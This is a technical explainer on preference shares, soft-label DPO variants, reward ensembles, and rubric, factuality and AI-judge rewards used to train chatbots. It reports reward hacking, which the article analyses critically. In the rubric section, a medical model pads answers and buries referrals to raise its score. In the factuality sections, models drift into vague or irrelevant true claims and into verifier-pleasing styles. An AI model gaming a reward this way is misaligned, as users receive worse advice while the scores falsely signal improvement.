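Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, state that the formula assumes a person comparing two responses sees the value of each as its score plus random noise, and chooses the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every response. If both assumptions are true, the share does measure strength, because noise will often make a slightly better response lose but will seldom make a much better one lose.

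The assumption fails when people disagree consistently. If seven people would always choose A and three would always choose B, the split doesn't come from noise, but the model still learns a reward difference of 0.85. If ten people all slightly prefer A and always choose it, the model learns a large difference from a weak preference. In both cases, it treats the share of people who choose A as a measure of how strongly people prefer it.

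Later training can magnify the difference. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores and penalize it for moving away from its starting point. The best chatbot under that objective writes each response with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)},$$

where π₀ is the original chatbot's probability and k sets how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose the original chatbot was equally likely to write A or B. With k = 1, it now writes A 7/3 times as often as B, which is 70% of the time. With k = 5, it writes A about 69 times as often, or 98.6% of the time. Three in ten people prefer B, but they will hardly ever see it.

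### When a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

Suppose that 70% of people prefer A by 0.1 units of utility, a measure of how good a response is for them, and 30% prefer B by 10 units. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, the label is 0.7 and the model ranks A first. But B has the higher average utility, by

$$0.3\times 10-0.7\times 0.1=2.93.$$

If the majority preferred A by 10 units and the minority preferred B by 0.1, A would be better by 6.97 on average, and the label would still be 0.7.

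Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a realistic example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, and asks its customers which responses they prefer. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer responses that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly improves its responses for most users but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

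If people with a slight preference don't vote for it every time, the model may rank the option with the higher average utility first, but it doesn't always. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, those who prefer A by 0.1 choose it only 52% of the time. B then gets 63% of all votes, and the model ranks it first. But if the majority prefers A by 1 unit, A gets 51% of the votes and the model ranks A first, although B is still better by 2.3 units on average.

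Each person's utility for a response differs from the average by some amount. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if these differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the model ranks responses by average utility. In the Pell Grant example, the differences don't follow the same distribution, because one group cares far more than the other about one particular response. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

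Average utility can favor the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Averaging also assumes that one person's unit of utility is worth as much as another's, which votes can't establish.

### Soft and hard labels as voting rules

With more than two responses, choosing between soft and hard labels means choosing between voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes a response gets against the others. The proof assumes that every response can have its own score and that all pairs are compared equally often.

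Suppose that 60 of 100 people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, and 10 rank them C, B, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others. B gets 40% against A and 90% against C, an average of 65%. A model trained on these vote shares therefore ranks B first, although 60 people prefer A to B. If the developer removes C from the data, the model ranks A first.

Voted labels also put A first, because A wins both of its contests. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of contests they win. (This is Daniel Halpern, not the Halpern who defines degrees of truth as fractions of agents.) The survey reports that many prominent systems use voted labels and discard the shares as noise. Soft labels favor responses that most people find acceptable, which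 critics of the Borda count regard as a bias towards blandness. Soft labels also make the scores depend on how many near-copies of each response the dataset contains.

Some sets of shares don't fit any scores. If 40 people rank the responses A > B > C, 30 rank them B > C > A and 30 rank them C > A > B, then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Each 70% share corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. Adding the two differences would predict that 84% prefer A to C, but only 40% do. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. In this example, the chatbot would write A 40% of the time, C 40% and B 20%.

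### Three ways to train on a label of 0.55

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the chatbot's own probabilities as scores, by comparing them with those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this training. With π for the chatbot, π_ref for the reference model and β for a constant that the developer chooses, the score difference is

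$$h=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right].$$

The chatbot's preference probability for A is then ρ = σ(h). It is initially 0.5 because the chatbot and the reference model start out the same.

Let p be the label, with A as the more popular response, so that p is at least 0.5. Ordinary DPO, conservative DPO and geometric DPO have the losses

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma(h),$$

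$$L_{\text{cDPO}}=-\left[\,p\ln\sigma(h)+(1-p)\ln\sigma(-h)\right],$$

$$L_{\text{GDPO}}=-\ln\sigma\big((2p-1)h\big).$$

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduced the last of these. The method replaces the probability of the preferred response, π(A), with the weighted geometric average π(A)^p π(B)^(1−p), and the probability of the other response, π(B), with π(A)^(1−p) π(B)^p. The ratio of these averages is (π(A)/π(B))^(2p−1), which gives the factor 2p − 1 in the loss.

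Each training step makes A more likely relative to B in proportion to a gradient factor. The factors are

$$w_{\text{DPO}}=1-\rho,\qquad w_{\text{cDPO}}=p-\rho,\qquad w_{\text{GDPO}}=(2p-1)(1-\rho'),$$

where ρ′ = σ((2p − 1)h). The table gives their values for a label of 0.55, at the start of training and after the chatbot's preference probability has reached 0.8.

| Method | Factor when ρ = 0.5 | Factor when ρ = 0.8 |
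|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Geometric DPO | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

In the last cell, ρ = 0.8, so h = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Multiplying h by 2p − 1 = 0.1 gives 0.139, so ρ′ is about 0.535 and the factor is 0.1 × 0.465 ≈ 0.047.

Ordinary DPO uses the label only to decide which response won. It trains the chatbot as strongly on a label of 0.55 as on one of 0.95, and stops only when the chatbot's preference is certain. Conservative DPO uses the label as a target. If the label for response A is 0.55 and the chatbot prefers A with probability 0.8, training lowers that probability to 0.55. Geometric DPO uses the label as a weight. In the same case it keeps strengthening the preference for A, but only slightly, and a pair with a label of 0.5 has no effect.

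At the start of training, conservative and geometric DPO have the same factor for any given label, because (2p − 1) × 0.5 equals p − 0.5. They diverge later because geometric DPO has no stopping point. On a single pair with a label of 0.55, enough training with geometric DPO would take the preference probability close to 1, so the output can't be a calibrated estimate of the share.

Geometric DPO also gives different results for a soft label and for the votes behind it. If a developer stores seven votes for A and three for B as separate hard labels, ordinary, conservative and geometric DPO have the same loss, and the best probability that A is preferred is 0.7. Ordinary DPO can therefore learn the vote share too, if the developer keeps every vote. If the developer stores a single label of 0.7 instead, conservative DPO still learns 0.7, but geometric DPO pushes the probability towards 1.

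Training a model to match a label of 0.55 makes sense if the number is a share or a credence and the developer wants a model that predicts it. Using the label as a weight makes sense if 0.55 means that response A is barely better, because then it matters little which response the chatbot writes. In the paper on geometric DPO, a label of 0.5 likewise means that the two responses are equally good. But a 0.5 could also come from two camps that each strongly reject the other's choice, and geometric DPO discards the pair in either case.

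### Human votes in the definition, AI feedback in the experiments

The paper on geometric DPO defines its labels as estimates of the probability that response A is preferred, obtained for example by averaging several people's votes. For the experiments, the researchers instead derived the labels from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. They showed it both responses and compared its probabilities for the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" as the better response, then averaged the results over both orders of the responses to reduce the model's bias towards a position. This procedure doesn't ensure that a label of 0.7 means seven in ten people would prefer A.

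On existing datasets, most of these labels were between 0.95 and 1, where the three losses differ little. The researchers therefore created new pairs with more labels in the middle and used them to train PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model. PaLM 2-L then judged the trained models' responses against others, such as those of GPT-4. On everyday planning tasks, models trained with geometric DPO won 72.4% of comparisons with GPT-4, while those trained with ordinary DPO won 66.2% and those trained with conservative DPO won 35.7%. On prompts that test helpfulness, the figures were 19.8%, 16.2% and 16.1%.

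Conservative DPO was nevertheless the best of the three at predicting which response PaLM 2-L would prefer. A simulation in the paper suggests why this need not produce better text. The researchers sampled actions from a distribution over 100 actions, with one peak among low-reward actions, and trained each method on pairs of the sampled actions. Conservative DPO learned the preference probabilities accurately, but the resulting policy still chose a low-reward action most often because that action was so common in the data. The formula with k lets a developer keep the same scores and move the policy further.

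The comparisons show that training with one loss instead of another can improve label prediction but lead to responses that the judge rates lower. The judge was the same model that supplied the labels, so the comparisons can't show that people would prefer the results. They also date from 2024 and involve models far less capable than current ones.

Methods from 2026 still treat preference labels in different ways. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses the same cross-entropy form as conservative DPO. Where an evaluator has not labelled a pair, the target is a model's estimate of the probability that a given kind of user would prefer the response. *RA-DPO* (2026), which concerns sexism detection, selects training pairs by annotators' agreement. *RE-PO* applies expectation–maximization, the procedure behind Dawid and Skene's method, to estimate the probability that each preference label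 is correct. This probability is a credence, and estimating it assumes that there is a correct preference.

### Asking how strong a preference is

Geometric DPO is equivalent to ordinary DPO with β replaced by β(2p − 1) for each pair. *SP^2DPO* (2026) also gives each pair its own β, but bases it on language models' assessments of the gap between the two responses. This separates which response people prefer from how different the responses are.

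Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking annotators about strength through another comparison. Given that A is better than B and C is better than D, the annotator says which preference is stronger. If it is the first, the scores should satisfy

$$r_A-r_B>r_C-r_D.$$

The weaker pair's difference is then the minimum for the stronger pair's. The researchers hold that minimum fixed during each training step, because the model could otherwise reduce its loss by reversing the weaker preference. People tend to be inconsistent when they put a number on their preference, and this method doesn't require them to.

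Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses, and used the score differences to decide which preferences were stronger. In one version, every pair served equally often as the stronger one. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this version predicted held-out preferences correctly about 8 percentage points more often than the best alternative. The gains came from weak preferences, while accuracy on strong ones fell somewhat. When the researchers drew the comparisons at random, strong preferences appeared more often in the training data, and the model's score differences followed the true ones more closely.

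The method can show that one person's preference for B is stronger than their preference for C, but not that a student's need for information about grants outweighs other readers' impatience with it, because no annotator feels both. To make that comparison, a developer needs evidence about what happens to the users, or a decision about how much weight to give each person's interests.

### Why people prefer different responses

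*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two datasets of human judgements. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as contested if annotators chose different responses, unless all of them found the responses tied or only slightly different. By this standard, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

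They read samples of the contested pairs and identified ten causes. A pair can have more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
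| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Knowing more about necklaces won't settle which length is better, so the label is naturally a share of the annotators' votes. It could become more definite if the annotators knew what this user wanted. A credence is more appropriate for errors, because an annotator who misses a false statement in a response may change their vote when somebody points it out.

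When a prompt is unclear, annotators may interpret it differently. For example, when told to pretend to be a database server, one chatbot introduces itself as a server and another displays a command prompt. Annotators who choose different responses may still agree about how good each response would be under either interpretation.

### Reward gaps on contested pairs

If a reward model learned the shares, it would give contested pairs smaller score differences than pairs on which people agree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One type predicted a helpfulness score for each response separately. When trained on aggregated scores, it gave an average score difference of 1.57 on pairs with an agreed winner, 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on the most sharply contested ones. The difference was 0.86 on pairs that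 most annotators called a tie. The model therefore scored contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

Training on every vote instead of the voted label made the Bradley–Terry model less decisive in general, but did not teach it which pairs divide people. On MultiPref, the model's average preference probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. To test whether the models could identify divisive pairs, Zhang and colleagues checked how often a sharply contested pair had a smaller score difference than an agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. The Bradley–Terry models scored 44% to 49%, whether trained on all votes or on voted labels.

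This is consistent with the calculation that turns 0.7 into 0.85. That calculation gives the best score difference for a pair whose share the model has learned, but these models had to recognize new contested pairs after training on a few votes per pair. In Kohli's experiments with sentence pairs, three to five annotators were usually too few to show which items were contested, and the same may be true here.

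AI judges have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of responses and allowed it to declare ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs with an agreed winner. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge chose compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. A developer who deliberately makes a chatbot cautious in disputed cases will therefore see its score fall, even though many people would have made the same choice.

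### Giving each response a mean and a variance

A Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. An alternative is to predict both the average value of a response and how much its value varies. If response A's value follows a bell curve with mean r_A and standard deviation s_A, and likewise for B, then

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

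where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 0.7 makes the fraction equal to about 0.52.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind on the full distribution of annotators' answers, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. It chose the preferred response as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did, and recognized contested pairs 58% to 62% of the time. A model that predicted the distribution of individual helpfulness scores reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These rates are better than guessing, but the models still miss much of the disagreement.

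Fang and colleagues point out that shares alone don't determine the means and variances. A mean difference of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives the same share as a mean difference of 5.2 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted shares unchanged, so the variance of a single response has no absolute meaning.

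Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds are enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the response's quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 50% chance of passing the high one, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the chance of passing the low threshold is only 69%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

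Fang and colleagues trained the preference part of the model on annotator shares and took the threshold labels from an existing reward model or from AI judges. Using a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, they raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 71.7% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels to between 78% and 82%. On another test, PPE-P, the plain Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, compared with 58.2% for the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

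The gain on RewardBench may come from information in the threshold labels rather than from a better account of disagreement. Those labels are based on a stronger model's scores, which the Bradley–Terry model did not receive. When researchers make the labels by comparing one AI judge's score for each response with two thresholds, the labels contain no disagreement between people, so the variance can partly reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict.

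The meaning matters because Fang and colleagues use the variance to select responses. Instead of the mean, they can rank responses by a low quantile, such as

$$r-1.28\,s$$

for the value that a response exceeds 90% of the time. When they picked the best of several responses in this way, lower quantiles led to higher scores from a separate reward model that served as the reference. If the variance expresses uncertainty about quality, this is reasonable caution. If it expresses differences in taste, the rule removes responses that some people love and others dislike. A bell curve is also a poor description of two camps, since it puts most people in the middle, where there may be nobody.

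### An ensemble whose votes match people's votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with an ensemble of weighted functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For a label of 0.7, seven of ten equally weighted functions would score A above B. Calibration depends only on which response each function scores higher, so the label remains a share of annotators and does not measure the size of the score difference.

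Exact agreement is too much to ask in practice, so they define an error. With q for the ensemble's share and p for the annotators' share, an ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

$$E\left[(q-p)^2\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. They prove that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε is always sufficient. One can see why by imagining that each function copies the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator. With k functions, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for an average squared error of 0.01, however many annotators there are.

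The proof shows that a small ensemble exists but not how to find it, because the developer sees only shares, not anyone's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known shares for every pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train the first on the shares and each later one on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after each addition.

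Even an ensemble that fits the preference shares perfectly may not contain the views that people hold. Suppose that half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is then split 50–50. The shares are the same if half the people rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second. An ensemble trained on the shares could match either population, so a developer can't rely on it to find the right compromise. Rankings of three or more responses would distinguish the two populations.

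Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM, whose "annotators" are models. Two to four reward models were enough to match the observed preference shares more closely than any single reward function could, and the improvement slowed after about six. The models in an ensemble also ranked new responses differently, so they had not all learned the same preferences.

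The single reward function in this comparison is a weak baseline because it can only output 0 or 1 for each pair. If the share is 0.7, its squared error is at least 0.3² = 0.09, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can output 0.7 and have no error. The experiment shows that combining several all-or-nothing votes can represent a share better than one vote, but it doesn't show that ensembles predict shares better than ordinary reward models trained on soft labels. The small number of annotators per pair also limits the test. With a true share of 0.7 and four annotators, even an ensemble that predicts the true share exactly has an expected squared error of about 0.05 when compared with the annotators' observed share.

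With an ensemble, a developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward function, which a Bradley–Terry probability does not allow. Users can then choose a chatbot, see several answers side by side or receive an answer from a chatbot picked at random according to the weights. In the admissions example, a low-income student could choose the chatbot that mentions the Pell Grant. If the company wants to give everyone the same answer, it can learn from the ensemble that 30% of users would prefer to have the information, but not that they need it far more than the others want to avoid it.

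## Scores between 0 and 1 for single answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on scores that a program or another model gives to single answers. An answer can get a reward of 0.7 because it meets seven of the ten criteria in a rubric, because a fact-checking system finds support for seven of its ten claims, or because an AI judge rates it 7 out of 10. A step in a mathematical solution can get 0.7 because a model that continues from that step reaches the right answer in seven of ten attempts.

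### A certain 0.7 and a 70% chance of 1

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so an answer that is certain to score 0.7 counts the same as one with a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring 0. A user may prefer one to the other. Someone who asks for the ten-digit code to a safe can't use seven correct digits, and would rather have a 70% chance of the whole code. Someone who asks for a packing list would probably rather have seven of the ten things they need than risk having none.

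This conflict doesn't arise if the reward is a credence. Suppose a judge gives a code 0.7 because it puts the probability that the whole code is right at 70%. If the judge is calibrated, checking the codes and replacing each 0.7 with 1 for a right code or 0 for a wrong one would leave the average reward unchanged.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small language model with a reward of this kind. A larger model, built by their own company, estimated the probability that a solution's final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. They had adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions. Training for 100 steps raised the small model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with ones and zeros from the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points. These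 credences thus trained the model about as well as the outcomes did, as one would expect if the credences are good.

For problems that the small model mostly failed, the researchers added partial credit. With r for the probability that the final answer is correct and g for the expected fraction of steps before the first error, the reward was

$$r+0.5\,(1-r)\,g.$$

This score is no longer a credence. A solution with r = 0.6 and g = 0.5 gets the same score, 0.7, as one with r = 0.5 and g = 0.8. Training on these problems gave 74.1% with this reward, 75.3% with the answer key alone and 75.7% with the answer key plus partial credit for wrong answers. The differences are too small to show which reward is best.

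### The share of rubric criteria met

Rubric rewards are common for tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice. A judge model checks each criterion i, giving s<sub>i</sub> = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is usually the weighted share

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the weights are equal and the answer meets seven of ten criteria, R is 0.7, which is a proportion of true parts, not a degree of truth.

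When a score is a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, even if the rubric treats that failure as invalidating the answer. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an "essential" criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. Suppose that telling the user to call an ambulance is essential and has a weight of 5, while ten minor criteria have a weight of 1 each. An answer that omits the ambulance but meets all the minor criteria scores 10/15, or 0.67, while an answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 5/15, or 0.33.

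*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that models learn to exploit this. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. Its coverage score, measured on detailed rubrics like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score, measured on physician-written criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

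The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited 300 answers from the untrained model, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Replacing that recommendation with a mention of one more item could therefore raise the reward.

They then changed how the criteria produced the reward.

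| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted share of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, all-or-nothing credit for each | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit for each | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten group for the whole rubric | 36.9 | 33.5 |

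The damage came from giving each criterion credit regardless of the others, not from graded scores as such, since partial credit for a group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. With the single group, all the answers that the model sampled for a prompt got the same reward in about two thirds of cases, which left nothing to learn from. This weakness makes training less efficient but doesn't affect what the score means.

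No version scored as high on appropriateness as the untrained model, and an AI judge rather than physicians scored the answers. With the weighted share, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Sometimes the judge scores each criterion between 0 and 1, and researchers interpret these scores differently. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) treats them as probabilities of events and the total as an expected utility. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats a score from 0.5 up to 1 as partial satisfaction. In a plain weighted sum, the interpretation doesn't affect the average reward, which depends only on the scores. But the second method sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. A single essential criterion at 0.7 doesn't trigger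 this rule. If the 0.7 means a 70% chance that the answer meets the criterion and a 30% chance that it fails completely, the reward should be zero 30% of the time.

### The share of claims that are supported

Factuality rewards split an answer into claims and check each against documents, often with the program VeriScore. The share of supported claims is again a proportion of true parts, but the answer determines how many parts there are. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for this share learned to write much shorter answers, since one correct fact scores as well as fifty and is far easier to produce. When detail was rewarded too, a model added correct facts that didn't answer the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

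Their final reward has three parts. With F supported claims out of T, it is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu B,$$

where B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. They reported that this training reduced the rate of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points on average.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, could not reproduce the gain. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model with each of five published methods, including this one. No method substantially improved the model's results on a common set of tests. With Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were true but did not address the prompt, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Amatya and colleagues trained for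 less time than the original papers did, so full training might do better.

Each claim's label also hides some uncertainty, because VeriScore gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which it finds no evidence. In Amatya and colleagues' check of 300 claims, where both human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches lowered the share of supported claims by about twenty points. A score of 0.7 therefore means that one system could support 70% of the claims from one source, and the proportion that are true may be much higher.

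### When partial credit favors vague answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a little-known lawyer. A specific answer makes ten claims about dates, places and cases, and seven are true. A vague answer makes three claims, that the person studied law, worked as a lawyer and advised clients, and all three are true. A rubric lists ten facts a good answer should contain. The specific answer includes seven of them, and the vague answer includes one.

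| Reward | Specific answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its claims that are true | 0.70 | 1 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Share of the rubric's ten facts | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 if it contains no false claim, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if it contains all ten facts, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

With partial credit, the vague answer scores higher when the score is the share of the answer's own claims that are true, because omissions don't lower it. If the score is instead the share of a fixed list that the answer gets right, the specific answer scores higher, and its three false claims don't count against it unless the rubric penalizes them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' bonus for detail can also change which answer scores higher. Without the judge's preference, the specific answer wins if λ is above about 0.16.

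Partial credit can also have either effect on hedging. Suppose a question has one right answer, and a grader gives 0.7 to the response "either A or B" if one of the two is right. If a model gives A a 40% chance and B a 30% chance, its expected score is 0.4 for answering "A" and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for hedging. If the chances are 60% and 10%, its expected score is 0.6 for answering "A" and still 0.49 for hedging. Without partial credit, naming the more likely answer is always better than hedging.

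Credit for declining to answer works similarly. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds.

### Graded and all-or-nothing rewards in training

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared three rewards by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with each. The first was a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, and the second was the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported. The third was 1 if a verifier model found no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The last column below gives the score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares the quality of answers.

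| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The model trained on the share of claims wrote more general and trivially true statements. The one trained with the all-or-nothing reward averaged 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but almost as many were correct, 8.6 instead of 8.8.

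This kind of all-or-nothing reward could also have produced vague answers, as the lawyer example shows, and "I don't know" always scores 1. A penalty for moving away from the original model probably prevented this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the penalty, the model began to write short, uninformative answers.

The result doesn't show that all-or-nothing scores are better in general, because the rewards differed in other ways. VeriScore checks whether each claim is supported, while the verifier checks the whole answer for contradictions. When the researchers converted the share of supported claims to a 1 or a 0, using 0.5 as the threshold, the quality of answers still fell. In a closer comparison, they had the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated higher. That is evidence that this verifier's grades were easy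 to manipulate, but an answer with one small error can still be more accurate than one with ten.

All-or-nothing rewards can also fail because models almost never earn them. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 21 of 6,000 answers passed. Each group had six answers, so the model could learn from at most 21 of the 1,000 groups. Answers with rubric scores as high as 0.92 received zero reward. With graded rewards, 62.2% of answers received a reward above zero. This is a strong reason to use graded rewards, but it applies equally whether 0.92 is a credence, a proportion or a degree of truth.

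Two other comparisons found little difference between graded and binary rewards. *Knowing When to Ask*, a 2026 paper on models that use tools, replaced a reward for exactly matching the reference answer with one for overlap in wording. Average accuracy was 48.2% with overlap and 48.0% with exact matches. *R3S* (2026) rewards translations of mathematics problems according to whether a model can still solve them. Accuracy was 46.8% with a graded reward and 47.4% with a binary one.

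*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) also notes that the choice of reward changes what the critic's predictions mean, which the accuracy figures don't show. The critic is a second model that predicts the final reward from unfinished work during training. If the reward is for exact matches, a prediction of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a correct answer. If the reward is for overlap, 0.7 is an expected reward, and the critic could predict it for work that is certain to end in a partly matching answer.

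### Averaged ratings from an AI judge

A developer can turn a rating from 1 to 5 into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so an average rating of 3.8 becomes 0.7. The average can come from repeated ratings or directly from the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating:

$$S=\sum_n n\,P(n).$$

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, recommend using the probabilities because single ratings are unreliable. They had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. One 70-billion-parameter judge rated the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 42.5%. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted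 by their probabilities, gives the same score every time and seldom produces ties.

But different distributions can have the same average. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge model may put all its probability on 7. Another may put 70% on 10 and 30% on 0 because of uncertainty about whether the answer's central claim is true. A third may give the same probabilities as the second because it has learned that 70% of people love such answers and 30% hate them. All three averages are 7, or 0.7 after rescaling, but this number represents the answer's quality for the first judge, the probability that the claim is true for the second, and the share of people who love such answers for the third.

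*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a wide distribution of a reward model's ratings as a sign that the model is uncertain, and one with several peaks as a way to represent disagreement among annotators. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise say that a judge's distribution contains information about uncertainty and disagreement that a single score loses. But a reader can't distinguish the second judge from the third by the shape of the distribution.

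The spread also depends on whether the judge reasons in writing before giving a rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the average rating predicts preferences better than the most likely rating does, but that the two become similar when the judge reasons first, because the distribution narrows. The reasoning may have resolved real uncertainty, or it may only have tied the rating to one view.

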